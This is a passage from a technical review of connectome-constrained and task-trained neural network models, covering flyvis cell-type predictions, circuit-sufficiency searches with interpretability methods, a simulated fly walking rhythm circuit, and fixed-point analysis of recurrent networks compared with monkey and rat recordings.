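In *Direction Selectivity of TmY Neurites in Drosophila*, Zhao, Ke and colleagues (2023) recorded from a related cell they named TmY-ds, which exchanges synapses with T4 and T5. Their recording supports the general idea that TmY cells can carry direction signals, but it does not settle whether TmY3 does. TmY-ds may simply inherit its tuning from T4 and T5, and its connections with them make it unlikely to be TmY3.

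In flyvis, TmY4 prefers moving bright edges, but *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) makes a competing prediction, using a later, complete map of an optic lobe and no training task. Seung traced which columns supply each TmY4 cell with input from Tm1, a cell type with a receptive field about one facet wide. These inputs form a horizontal strip, so Seung predicts that TmY4 responds to dark horizontal features and helps the fly see shapes.

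The two predictions could both be partly right, since a cell can respond to orientation and motion. TmY4 also receives some input from the ON cell Mi1. The predictions may differ because training a network only to estimate motion does not reward it for developing cells that detect shape. Recording TmY4's responses to still dark bars and moving bright edges would show which prediction is closer. Similar disagreements probably exist elsewhere in the optic lobe, where, according to Seung, physiologists have recorded the visual responses of less than 20% of the more than 200 cell types.

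### What a connectome leaves undetermined

A small example shows why identical wiring can produce different activity. Suppose two identical cells excite each other, and a connectome gives the number of synapses but not their strength. Let $\tau$ be each cell's time constant and $w$ the strength of the connection. While both cells are above threshold, a flash that drives them equally leaves activity that decays with time constant $\tau/(1-w)$. This is 100 ms both when $\tau$ is 50 ms and $w$ is 0.5 and when $\tau$ is 20 ms and $w$ is 0.8. The difference between the two cells' activity decays with time constant $\tau/(1+w)$, which is 33 ms in the first case and 11 ms in the second. Recording the cells after a flash that drives them unequally would therefore distinguish the two versions, while any number of recordings with equal flashes would not.

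Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found in 2025 that connectivity alone often leaves such ambiguity. According to Dhawan's summary of their study, recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can resolve it. In flyvis, Lappalainen and colleagues needed only the preferred direction of T4c to pick out the networks in which Mi4 and Mi9 also had the correct preferences. Recording a cell that behaves the same way in every cluster would not have helped them choose between clusters.

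Lappalainen and colleagues tested when wiring is most informative by using artificial networks whose activity they already knew. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and used them in place of animals. For each one, they trained a second network with the same connections and signs but unknown strengths, then compared the activity of corresponding neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. When the second network also received estimates of the connection strengths, with errors of up to 50%, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every connection density. Flyvis falls between having no information about strengths and having these estimates, because synapse counts give relative strengths only within a pair of cell types.

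A referee questioned both results. Training had pulled the strengths towards the noisy estimates, so the referee thought the high correlation was almost guaranteed. The referee also argued that many neurons in a densely connected network have nearly the same connections and can exchange roles during training, so a low correlation between corresponding neurons doesn't show that the networks use different mechanisms. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that wiring still identifies each neuron unless every possible connection is present, and they dropped the fully connected case. Their reply addresses how to label the neurons, but two neurons with almost identical wiring could still exchange roles, so the test probably overstates how much the mechanism varies in dense networks.

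Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, tested whether task performance can be used to choose among the solutions a connectome allows. They retrained ensembles of connectome-constrained models of the fly's motion pathway under nominally identical conditions. The new networks performed the task about equally well, but the cluster of networks with the lowest task error did not reliably match the tuning that physiologists had measured. Small changes in performance were enough to change the ranking of the clusters.

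This weakens Lappalainen and colleagues' reply that task error can rank the hypotheses. In their own ensemble, the average error of the upward-tuned T4c cluster was only about 0.4% lower than that of the downward-tuned cluster, and another round of training could plausibly reverse the difference. The correlation of 0.60 between performance and realistic tuning can hold across many networks even if task error doesn't identify the right cluster in a particular ensemble. Dhawan found a weaker association in the released networks, a rank correlation of −0.33 between task error and the number of correctly tuned subtypes, although the release does not document exactly how that error was calculated.

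Karaneen and colleagues conclude that modellers need additional criteria for selecting networks. Recordings can provide them, as with T4c, but a recording used to select a network cannot also test it independently. Once T4c recordings have been used to select flyvis networks, the responses of cells such as Mi4 and Mi9 can still test them. The known preferences of TmY3's input cells have already helped to choose a cluster, so the test for TmY3 has to be a recording from TmY3 itself.

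## Searching for sufficient circuits inside models of the fly

Recordings can narrow an ensemble of trained networks down to a few, but researchers still have to work out which of the 604 classes of connection in each network produce the behaviour. Researchers who study language models approach this kind of problem by searching for a sufficient circuit. Unlike the components of a language model, those of a connectome-constrained network have counterparts in an animal, so a successful search yields a list of cells that an experimenter could look for in a fly.

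### Criteria for a circuit

Researchers judge a proposed circuit by three criteria. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full network's behaviour. Minimality means that removing any component breaks the circuit. Completeness means that the circuit contains everything the network uses for the behaviour, including components that matter only when others fail. To test completeness, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and the full network and check whether both are affected similarly.

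A circuit can be faithful and minimal without being complete. If two cells have the same function, a search for a minimal circuit will discard one of them. Removing the other then stops the circuit from working, but not the full network, which still contains the discarded cell.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned related criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published language-model circuits. The circuits that researchers had built into a model met the criteria well, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

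### What replaces a removed signal

All three criteria depend on what "removing" a component means. For example, the connection from Mi9 to T4 steadily inhibits T4 in the dark. Setting the connection to zero removes this steady inhibition along with its changes over time, which leaves T4 more excitable than normal. Replacing the connection's signal with an average removes only the changes. Replacing it with the signal from another stimulus tests whether the connection carries information that distinguishes the two stimuli.

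Replacing a connection's signal with its average can also preserve information that the replacement was meant to remove. Suppose a connection delivers an average current of 3 when stripes move to the right and 0 when they move in other directions. If a researcher replaces its signal with the average from the clip under test, the target cell receives a current of 3 during rightward motion only, so the rest of the network still receives information about direction.

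Dhawan showed that this can badly mislead a search in flyvis. With averages from the same clip, a search needed a median of 4.5 connections to reproduce most of the network's behaviour, and it succeeded in 16 of 20 cases. Only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the photoreceptors to the decoder, so in the other 13 no light signal could have reached the output. Dhawan therefore took the averages from clips of stripes moving in three directions other than the test direction.

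### An answer key for attribution

Testing every component of a language model takes too much computation, so researchers usually check attribution methods on circuits they planted themselves, or with indirect measures. Flyvis is small enough for an exhaustive test. In ten of the released networks, Dhawan removed each of the 604 classes of connection in turn and measured the effect,

$$e_j=\frac{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\setminus j}}{M_{\text{clean}}},$$

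where $M_{\text{clean}}$ is the strength of the motion signal that the intact network's decoder reports and $M_{\setminus j}$ is its strength without connection $j$. Dhawan did this for two behaviours. One was the response to ordinary moving stripes. The other was the response to stripes that swap light and dark at each step, for which the networks report motion in the opposite direction. The second response was very weak in six of the ten networks, at 2.1% of the first or less, so some of its effect sizes are unreliable.

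These measurements serve as the answer key for attribution. Edge attribution patching, one of the methods Dhawan tested, applies the gradient estimate of activation patching to connections. Let $c_j(t)$ be the current that connection $j$ delivers at time $t$, $r_j(t)$ the current that replaces it, and $g_j(t)$ the gradient of the output with respect to that current. The estimated drop in the output is

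$$\sum_t g_j(t)\,\big(c_j(t)-r_j(t)\big).$$

If the intervention sets the connection to zero, $r_j$ is zero and the estimate is the gradient times the whole current. If it substitutes an average, the estimate has to subtract that average.

Suppose connection A delivers a current of 10 on every clip, while connection B delivers 3 on the test clip and 0 on the others, and both gradients are 1. The estimated effect of setting each current to zero is 10 for A and 3 for B. If each current is instead replaced with its average from the other clips, the estimated effect is 0 for A and 3 for B. Scores calculated for one intervention would therefore rank the two connections in the wrong order for the other.

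In the table, the true effects come from replacement with averages from other clips. The rank correlation compares the order of all 604 estimates with the order of the true effects. The AUROC is the probability that a connection from the true top 20 ranks above one outside it.

| Attribution method | Intervention assumed by the score | Rank correlation | AUROC | True top 20 found in the method's top 20 |
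|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Setting to zero | 0.126 | 0.933 | 9.7 |
| Edge attribution patching | Replacement with the average | 0.872 | 0.970 | 13.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Setting to zero | 0.06 | 0.918 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Replacement with the average | 0.48 | 0.947 | 10.1 |

Matching the score to the intervention greatly improved the estimates of how much each connection matters, but it helped less with finding the most important ones. Either score could be used to make a shortlist, though the list would miss some important connections. Even at an AUROC of 0.970, a connection from the true top 20 ranks, on average, behind about 18 of the 584 connections outside the top 20.

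The simpler method also did better than integrated gradients. This is probably because integrated gradients scales all 604 connections together, so it passes through states in which most of the network is weak, while the answer key is based on removing one connection from an otherwise intact network.

The choice of intervention can also produce a false biological finding. One comparison identified important connections by replacing their signals with averages from the same clip, but used attribution scores designed for setting signals to zero. Inhibitory connections made up 56% of the important connections that integrated gradients missed and 63% of those that edge attribution patching missed, so a researcher might have concluded that attribution overlooks inhibition. With averages from other clips and scores matched to that intervention, the figures fell to 44% and 50%, close to the 43–46%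 share of inhibitory connections among all important connections.

### Why the most important connections are not a circuit

Dhawan next used eight clips of moving stripes to test whether the connections with the largest individual effects could together produce the behaviour. A set of connections counted as reproducing a clip if, with every other connection set to zero, the decoded direction was within 45° of the full network's, the decoded strength was between half and twice the full network's, and there was no runaway activity. Dhawan considered a set sufficient if it reproduced at least six clips.

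Circuits built by keeping the connections with the largest true individual effects needed a median of 320 connections to pass. Circuits built from the edge attribution patching ranking needed all 604. A greedy search, which adds whichever connection helps most at each step, did not pass within 60 connections in any of the ten networks.

A looser criterion would have made the search look successful. When Dhawan required only that a set keep more than 80% of the output on one clip, the search found sets of two to eight connections. These sets reproduced the output on at most two of the eight clips, because removing most of the network can amplify or reverse the output as well as weaken it.

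Individual effects do not add up because connections can stand in for one another. To measure this, a researcher can compare how much damage removing component $i$ adds when component $j$ has already gone with how much it adds when $j$ is still there. Let $D(A)$ be the damage after removing a set $A$, and let $A+i$ stand for that set together with $i$. The interaction between $i$ and $j$ is

$$\gamma_{ij}(A)=\big[D(A+i+j)-D(A+j)\big]-\big[D(A+i)-D(A)\big].$$

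Suppose nothing else has been removed and the intact network has no damage, so $D(A)=0$. Removing $i$ alone costs 0, removing $j$ alone costs 0, and removing both costs 0.8. Then

$$\gamma_{ij}=(0.8-0)-(0-0)=0.8.$$

A ranking by individual effects would put both components at the bottom, and discarding the lowest-ranked components would remove 80% of the behaviour. If removing both does as much damage as the sum of removing each alone, $\gamma$ is zero. A negative $\gamma$ means that the second removal adds less damage than it would cause alone, for example because the first has already destroyed the behaviour.

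The result also depends on $A$. Suppose any one of three cells can do a job alone, and removing all three lowers performance by 0.8. Every pair then has an interaction of 0 in the intact network, but once one cell is removed, the remaining pair has an interaction of 0.8. A search that tests only single cells and pairs in the intact network would miss all three cells.

### Cell-type circuits that differ between networks

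Experimenters can silence a cell type more easily than one class of connection, so Dhawan also searched for sufficient sets of cell types. Silencing most types would cut off most of the decoder's 34 inputs, so Dhawan dropped the decoder from this test and measured the tuning of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes directly. A subtype passed if it kept at least half of its direction selectivity and its preferred direction stayed within 45° of its direction in the full network. A set of cell types counted as sufficient if six of the eight subtypes passed. Because the test compares each network only with its own intact version, a network can pass even if its T4 cells prefer different directions from those in a fly.

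The search started with 21 cell types (the photoreceptors, the cells of the first processing layer, the lamina, and T4 and T5) and added other types one at a time. It met the criterion within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 networks, after a median of seven. Mi1 was in all 25 successful sets, TmY15 in 23, Mi4 in 17 and Mi9 in 16. The other added types varied from network to network. Dhawan found no association between whether the search succeeded in a network and that network's task error.

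Physiologists already have a list of cell types that they consider the fly's motion pathway, and Dhawan predicted that keeping only those would be enough in at least seven of the ten best-ranked networks. It was enough in one of those ten, and in four of all 50. The list still did much better than random sets of the same size, which almost always scored 0 out of 8. In 35 networks, it beat all 20 random sets.

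The successful sets were also less faithful than the criterion suggested, because it put no limit on how strongly the cells responded. In the ten best-ranked networks, where Dhawan ran both the cell-type search and a matching connection search, six cell-type sets succeeded. Dhawan then checked whether the difference between each subtype's responses to preferred and opposite motion was between half and twice its value in the full network. Only two of the six sets passed, and one of the others had only one subtype within these limits.

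Dhawan also pruned individual connections in those six networks. The four to nine added cell types had brought 71 to 164 connections with them, and pruning removed all but 13 to 31 of these while the circuits still met the original criterion. The search could not remove the 184 connections of the starting core, so the resulting circuits had 197 to 215 connections. A different pruning order could have left different connections. Dhawan did not apply the check on response strength to the pruned circuits.

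Dhawan also silenced T4 and T5 together. Of the 50 networks, 40 then reproduced at most two of the eight clips, but two still reproduced six. Unlike the fly, the networks that still work without these cells seem to have another route to the motion signal. Part of the damage in the others, however, may come from the decoder, which loses eight of its inputs.

### Illusions in flyvis and in ordinary networks

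A circuit found in flyvis is a better hypothesis about the fly if the wiring makes flyvis behave in ways that other networks do not. Dhawan trained ordinary convolutional networks of three sizes on the same task as flyvis and tested both kinds of network on two motion illusions. The smallest convolutional network had 8,161 parameters, as many as flyvis and its decoder combined, and the largest had nearly a million.

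The first illusion is reverse-phi, in which a pattern swaps light and dark each time it moves and appears to move backwards. Flies are susceptible to it, and their T4 and T5 cells respond to it. But the test is uninformative with regular stripes, because swapping their light and dark is the same as shifting them by half a period. If the stripes move a quarter of a period forward and also swap, the total shift is three quarters of a period forward, which looks identical to a quarter backward. Forty-nine of the 50 flyvis networks detected backward motion, as any working motion detector would.

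Dhawan then used a version from fly experiments, with grey stripes between the stripes that swap. Depending on speed, between 14 and 46 of the 50 flyvis networks reversed when the stripes repeated every 30°, and between 1 and 37 when they repeated every 90°. The convolutional networks reversed too, including all five small and all five medium ones at one speed and spacing. This version still contains the equivalent backward motion and also makes the whole screen flicker, so even a consistent reversal would not have shown that a network uses the fly's mechanism.

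The second illusion is a stationary pattern in which brightness repeatedly rises gradually and then drops sharply. Flies turn when they see it, and they turn much less when experimenters silence T4 and T5. Before running the simulation, Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 flyvis networks would respond as if the pattern were moving in the direction flies turn, that this response would be at least 10% as strong as their response to moving stripes, and that its direction would reverse when the pattern was flipped.

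Three networks met the criterion for each orientation of the pattern, but none met it for both. The median response was under 3% of the response to moving stripes. None of the convolutional networks met the criterion either. Training on optic flow may have suppressed responses to still images, since any motion reported for a still image counts as an error, but Dhawan did not test this. The simulation also used approximate brightness values and included no eye movements.

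Flyvis contains T4 and T5 cells with roughly the right wiring but lacks a response that depends on these cells in the fly. Any circuit extracted from it will lack that response too. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the wiring, because the two families also differ in recurrence, decoder and length of training, and Dhawan could not confirm that they were trained on the same data.

### A three-neuron circuit for walking

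The best-known circuit search in a connectome model concerns walking. Many animals can produce walking movements without input from the brain or rhythmic signals from the legs, so physiologists have long assumed that these animals have a central pattern generator, a circuit that turns a steady command into a rhythm. No one had identified such a circuit for walking in any species when Pugliese, Chou and colleagues searched for one in a simulation of the fly's ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of the spinal cord (*Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, 2025).

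Their network contains 4,604 neurons connected with the control of the front legs: 1,318 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain, 144 motor neurons and 3,142 neurons that synapse onto motor neurons. The firing rate $r_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau_i\dot r_i=\left[r_i^{\max}\tanh\!\left(\frac{a_i}{r_i^{\max}}\Big(I_i+b\sum_j w_{ij}r_j-\theta_i\Big)\right)\right]_+-r_i .$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a minus sign if neuron $j$ is inhibitory. $I_i$ is external input and $b$ is a constant that scales the synapses. The brackets set negative values to zero. Unlike flyvis, the network is not trained. Pugliese and colleagues drew each neuron's time constant $\tau$, gain $a$, threshold $\theta$ and maximum rate $r^{\max}$ at random from plausible ranges, and repeated the simulation with many draws.

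They first activated 933 excitatory descending neurons one at a time and scored, from 0 to 1, how rhythmically the leg motor neurons fired. Only 37 scored above 0.5 on average. One of the strongest was DNg100, which earlier experiments had shown to start forward walking even in headless flies.

Then they pruned the network by silencing one neuron at a time with DNg100 active, choosing quiet neurons more often than active ones. They restored a neuron if silencing it dropped the rhythm score below 0.5, and otherwise left it out. They continued until they could remove no more neurons. In 636 of 1,024 runs, the search ended with the same three neurons, which they call E1, E2 and I1.

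The synapse counts suggest how these neurons make a rhythm. DNg100 excites E1 (187 synapses), E1 excites E2 (539) and E2 excites I1 (71). I1 then inhibits both E1 (531) and E2 (172). Each step takes time, so excitation builds up before the inhibition arrives and shuts it off. I1 is then no longer excited, the inhibition fades, and DNg100 starts the cycle again. No neuron in the model can produce a rhythm alone, and theory suggests that a rhythm needs at least three units this simple. One excitatory and one inhibitory cell can oscillate only if the excitatory cell excites itself. Fly neurons rarely do this, so two excitatory cells have to excite each other.

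The three-neuron circuit is faithful by Pugliese and colleagues' criterion, since it scored about as well as the full network, but it is not complete. Silencing E1 or E2 in the full network abolished the rhythm, while silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took over. A search in the connectome of a female fly usually kept E1 and E2, along with a different inhibitory neuron, I2, and an additional excitatory neuron.

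The three-neuron circuit also reproduces only the existence of a rhythm. In the full simulation, stronger activation of DNg100 produced faster leg rhythms. Pugliese and colleagues confirmed this in headless flies, which stepped faster when stronger light drove their DNg100 neurons. In the three-neuron circuit, input strength does not affect the frequency, so whatever controls walking speed is among the neurons the search removed.

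### A second test of the walking circuit

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, tested the three-neuron result in the same simulator on 32 new draws of the neurons' parameters. They tested a set of 148 neurons, made up of E1, E2 and I1 plus the input (DNg100) and output (144 motor neurons) that any test of the circuit needs. They measured damage as the drop in the rhythm score relative to the full network and allowed an average drop of up to 0.05. The table shows the results of keeping the 145 input and output neurons plus various others.

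| Other neurons kept | Average damage | Draws in which the rhythm survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| E1, E2 and I1 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| Any one or two of E1, E2 and I1 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| Three random neurons | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| E1, E2 and I2 | 0.078 | 31 of 32 |
| E1, E2, I1 and I2 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |

In the first row, the input and output neurons alone produce no rhythm, so the three neurons are responsible for it. This comparison is necessary because in a separate simulation of a nerve cord circuit with 2,488 neurons, the input and output neurons alone reproduced 95% of the response, and a search that removed all the others had found nothing.

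The published set passed on all 32 draws, so its failure rate is below about 9% with 95% confidence. Its average damage was low but reached 0.332 on one draw. No smaller subset of the published circuit was sufficient. Each of its three neurons belongs to a pair of cells of the same type, and replacing any one with its partner also destroyed the rhythm. Mahdavi and colleagues did not test small sets of other neurons, and there are about 15 billion ways to choose three neurons from the 4,459 candidates.

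Their own search did not start from the published circuit. It removed large groups of neurons at once and, whenever the rhythm failed, split the group and tested the parts. Five of seven runs reached 148 neurons, and three of these recovered the published set. The other two had I2 in place of I1, which passes at a tolerance of 0.10 but not at 0.05, so the number of sufficient circuits depends on the tolerance a researcher chooses. The agreement with the published set is a check on the search but not independent evidence for the circuit, because both searches used the same simulator and much the same measure of rhythm.

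Mahdavi and colleagues also measured the interactions. For E1 and E2, $\gamma$ was −0.89. Losing either neuron already destroys the rhythm, so losing both adds almost nothing. Pairs that included I1 had values near zero, between about −0.06 and −0.10. If the measurements had been made inside the 148-neuron set, where any single or double removal costs 0.912, all three pairs should have a value of about

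$$(0.912-0.912)-(0.912-0.017)\approx-0.89 .$$

The weak values for I1 make more sense as the result of removing it from the full network, where other inhibitory neurons compensate for its loss. Twenty-four random pairs of neurons elsewhere in the network each had an interaction of exactly 0. With almost 10 million possible pairs, random sampling would rarely find the ones that matter.

Finally, they changed the task but kept the same simulator and search. The first task, the published one, required the active motor neurons' average rhythm score to reach 0.5. The second required at least half as many rhythmic motor neurons as the full network had. Besides the input and output neurons, the best circuit found for the first task had 10 neurons and the best one for the second had four. These were 11 different neurons, three of which were in both circuits.

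This is weaker evidence for separate circuits than it appears. E1 and E2 are two of the three shared neurons, so the excitatory core was the same. The search also did not find the smallest circuit for the first task, since the published three neurons pass it at the same tolerance. The second task was also easy, because about one rhythmic motor neuron was enough to pass it. A fairer comparison would test each circuit on the other's task and repeat the search until it found no smaller sets.

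### What sufficiency in a model implies for the fly

Pugliese and colleagues showed that the wiring among a few identified cells can produce a leg rhythm under simple assumptions about how neurons work, so these cells are a good candidate for the fly's rhythm generator. The result doesn't show that they are enough in a living fly, because the simulation removes neurons that the fly keeps, and a rhythm score measures little of walking as a whole. Even in the full simulation, some muscles that should be active in walking, such as the main ones that bend the tibia, were silent or had no rhythm, and the left and right legs did not coordinate. Real E1 and E2 cells might also produce bursts by themselves, so the fly's rhythm could depend on a property that the model lacks.

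An independent search without a simulation found a partly different circuit. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, Salil Bidaye and colleagues traced the direct connections from descending neurons that start or stop walking, and found five neurons. One of them is among the three in the simulated DNg100 circuit. Two are in the five-neuron circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found for another descending neuron, DNb08. That circuit also contains E1 and E2. Bidaye's five neurons also connect to cells that inhibit the circuit on the opposite side, which may produce the left–right alternation that the simulation lacks.

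Experimenters can't test sufficiency in a fly as they can in a model, because they would have to silence thousands of other neurons while the animal still tries to walk. They can test necessity, one cell type at a time, and for this the full simulation is a better guide than the minimal circuit. If the simulation is right, silencing E1 or E2 should stop the rhythm that DNg100 drives, and silencing I1 should not. If silencing I1 did stop it, the result would seem to support the three-neuron circuit but would contradict the full model from which that circuit came. The experiments with light tested only the descending neurons. Frontier's *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (2026), a summary of the version that *Nature* published in October 2026, notes that nobody has silenced any of the three cells in a living fly.

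In flyvis, the cell types that recur across networks are the best candidates for the same kind of test. Mi1 was in every successful set, and Strother and colleagues have already shown by silencing it that the fly's T4c cells depend on it. TmY15 was in 23 of the 25 sets but is not on the physiologists' list of motion-pathway cells. If silencing TmY15 in a fly left the tuning of T4 and T5 unchanged, the networks would probably be using it for something that the fly does another way.

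## Recurrent networks trained on the animal's task and compared with population recordings

Researchers have no wiring diagram with identified cell types for the frontal cortex of a monkey or a rat. Single neurons there are also hard to label by function because one cell often responds to the stimulus, the task rule and the upcoming choice. Researchers therefore train a recurrent network on the animal's task and compare the network's activity with that of the whole recorded population. No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so the resulting hypothesis describes how the population's activity changes over time but does not specify which cells to silence in an experiment.

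### Fixed-point analysis

Training determines what such a network does but leaves open how it does it. The usual way to find out comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. They treat the state of a network with $N$ units as one point moving through an $N$-dimensional space. In their notation, the equation for a recurrent network given earlier reads, for each unit,

$$\dot{x}_i=-x_i+\sum_k J_{ik}r_k+\sum_k B_{ik}u_k,\qquad r_i=h(x_i),$$

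where $x_i$ is the unit's internal state, $r_i$ its firing rate, $u$ the input, and $J$ and $B$ hold the connection strengths. The right-hand side of the first equation, written $F(x)$, gives the speed and direction in which the state is moving.

The analysis begins by finding states where activity barely changes. Researchers define

$$q(x)=\tfrac12\lvert F(x)\rvert^2,$$

which is half the squared speed, and let an optimiser reduce it, starting from many states that the network passes through while doing the task. Where $q$ reaches zero, the state is a fixed point. Where it is small but not zero, the state is a slow point, which can serve as a memory if the task lasts only a few seconds.

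Near such a state $x^*$, the network behaves almost like a linear system. A small displacement $\delta x$ changes as

$$\dot{\delta x}\approx M\,\delta x+F(x^*),\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}=-\delta_{ij}+J_{ij}h'(x_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, and $F(x^*)$ is zero or negligible. The eigenvalues of $M$ then show what happens in each direction. Displacements shrink where the real part is negative, grow where it is positive and persist where it is close to zero. (For the integrators described earlier, an eigenvalue of 1 meant persistence because it belonged to the connections alone. $M$ also includes the leak, which shifts that value to 0.)

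Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables, $\dot{x}_1=(1-x_1^2)x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2=x_1/2-x_2$. Its fixed points are $(0,0)$, $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(-1,-\tfrac12)$. At the last two, both eigenvalues are −1, so nearby activity settles there. At $(0,0)$ the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, which makes it a saddle. Activity approaches it along one direction and leaves along the other, ending at one of the two stable states. Running the system forward would almost never reveal the saddle, so the analysis minimises $q$ instead.

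They then applied the method to a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs, each output trained to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three remembered signs, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. Two of the 26 had no obvious use. To check whether a saddle controlled the switch between two memories, they increased the size of an input pulse in small steps. The network's path passed closer and closer to the saddle until it crossed to the other memory.

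### Reading off the selective direction

In a line attractor, each fixed point has one eigenvalue near zero. The corresponding eigenvector, $\rho$, points along the line. $M$ also has a left eigenvector for the same eigenvalue, a vector $s$ with $s^\top M=0$, called the selection vector. Since

$$\frac{d}{dt}(s\cdot\delta x)=s^\top M\,\delta x=0,$$

the quantity $s\cdot\delta x$ stays constant while every other part of the displacement decays. If $s$ is scaled so that $s\cdot\rho=1$, an input pulse $i$ ends up moving the network along the line by exactly $s\cdot i$.

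The distance a pulse finally moves the network along the line can differ greatly from the pulse's immediate effect. Let $p$ be the network's position along the line and $d$ its distance from the line, with $\dot p=kd$ and $\dot d=-d$. If a pulse moves the network from $p=d=0$ to $p=d=1$, the network settles at $p=1+k$ as $d$ decays. A context signal that makes $k=1$ doubles the initial step along the line, while one that makes $k=-1$ cancels it, so the pulse has no lasting effect.

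### Monkeys judging motion or colour

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, found this mechanism in a trained network and proposed that the brain uses it too. They trained two macaques, A and F, to watch a patch of coloured moving dots and respond by looking at one of two targets. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, so the same dots could require opposite answers.

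They recorded 388 single units and 1,014 multi-unit signals, mostly in separate sessions, in and around the frontal eye field, an area involved in choosing eye movements. They pooled the recordings and used regression to find the directions along which the population's activity varied with choice, motion, colour and context. As a monkey viewed the dots, activity moved gradually along the choice direction. Motion and colour pushed it sideways in proportion to their strength, almost as much when the monkey had to ignore them as when it had to use them. In monkey A, strong irrelevant motion caused a larger deflection than relevant motion of medium strength, although the irrelevant motion hardly affected the choice.

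This counted against the common idea that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues also rejected two models in which the direction of the input or of the choice signal rotates between contexts. The colour evidence from monkey F was unclear because the monkey's colour signal looked much like a choice signal, as early filtering would predict.

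They then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. In every trial it received a context signal and noisy motion and colour signals, both at full strength, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end. Its activity showed the same main features as the monkeys'. Fixed-point analysis found one line attractor for each context. The selection vector was parallel to the relevant input and orthogonal to the irrelevant one, so an irrelevant pulse pushed the state along the line and the network's dynamics then pulled it back.

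One conspicuous mismatch was that the sideways deflections in the monkeys' activity faded before the dots disappeared, while the network's lasted as long as the input. Mante and colleagues attribute this to weaker sensory input to prefrontal cortex after the monkey has decided. They also trained two variants of the network. One had a curve of slow points, along which activity drifted towards one choice, instead of a true line attractor. The other had a saddle between the two choices. Both selected inputs in the same way, so the line attractor was a less secure part of the hypothesis than the selection vector.

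The study did not test the selection vector in the animals. The vector depends on the recurrent connections, and trial-averaged recordings don't reveal it directly. A direct test would require pushing the activity of a monkey's neurons off the choice direction and tracking how it returns in each context.

### Rats that solve the task in different ways

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, designed a version of the task that let them track the effect of each piece of evidence. Rats heard a 1.3-second train of brief tones, each high or low and from the left or the right. In one context the rat had to turn to the side with more tones, and in the other it had to report whether high or low tones were more frequent. The trajectories computed from recordings of 3,495 putative neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats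 were much like those of the monkeys.

An input affects the choice more when it is relevant if $s\cdot i$ is larger in that context. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between the contexts and a bar for their average, Pagan and colleagues split this difference into three parts:

$$\Delta(s\cdot i)=\bar{s}\cdot\Delta i_{\perp}+\bar{s}\cdot\Delta i_{\parallel}+\Delta s\cdot\bar{i}.$$

The first term is indirect input modulation, in which the input changes at right angles to the line attractor. The second is direct input modulation, in which the input changes along the attractor. The third is a change in the selection vector, as in the network of Mante and colleagues. Every network with parallel line attractors that solves the task uses some mixture of the three.

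The two-variable example can show each on its own. In the table, the first number in a vector is the component along the line. The input is $(1,1)$ and the selection vector is $(1,1)$ whenever the feature is relevant.

| What context changes | Input when irrelevant | Selection vector when irrelevant | Position just after the pulse, relevant / irrelevant | Final position, relevant / irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
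| Selection vector | $(1,1)$ | $(1,-1)$ | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Input, at right angles to the line | $(1,-1)$ | $(1,1)$ | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Input, along the line | $(-1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | 1 / −1 | 2 / 0 |

All three give the same decision. With direct input modulation, the contexts differ immediately, while in the other two cases the difference develops gradually. The first two rows also have identical positions along the line at every moment, so measurements of the choice direction alone cannot distinguish them.

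Pagan and colleagues also found that the earlier analysis could attribute contextual effects only to the selection vector. In the equations for $x$, an input adds the same amount $Bu$ whatever state the network is in, so the linearised input cannot change with context. Linearising the firing rates avoids this, because a pulse changes each rate in proportion to the slope $h'(x_i)$, which the context signal can alter. They trained 1,000 networks and analysed them this way, and most still clustered near a pure change in the selection vector.

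However, Pagan and colleagues engineered networks that work with any chosen mixture of the three mechanisms, and all of them produced trajectories qualitatively like those in the animals. Training had produced only a small part of the range of solutions consistent with the recordings.

In the recorded rats, the difference between contexts in a tone's effect on the choice direction appeared at once in some animals and grew slowly in others, and it could vary between location and pitch within one rat. If position along the choice direction drives behaviour, a tone just before the decision should show the full effect of context in the fast case and hardly any in the slow case. The shape of the neural response did correlate with the changing weight that the rat gave to tones, with a correlation of −0.73 across both features in all seven rats (the theory predicts a negative sign). Shared noise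 is an unlikely explanation because the neural measure used tones from the first half of each train and the behavioural measure used tones from the second half. Seven rats are a small sample, and the method cannot yet distinguish a changed selection vector from indirect input modulation.

### What matching trajectories can rule out

A match between network and recorded trajectories is evidence against mechanisms that would have produced different trajectories. For example, the recordings from monkey A are evidence against irrelevant input being completely removed before it reaches prefrontal cortex. But they can't distinguish mechanisms that predict the same average trajectories, and the engineered networks show that there are many of these.

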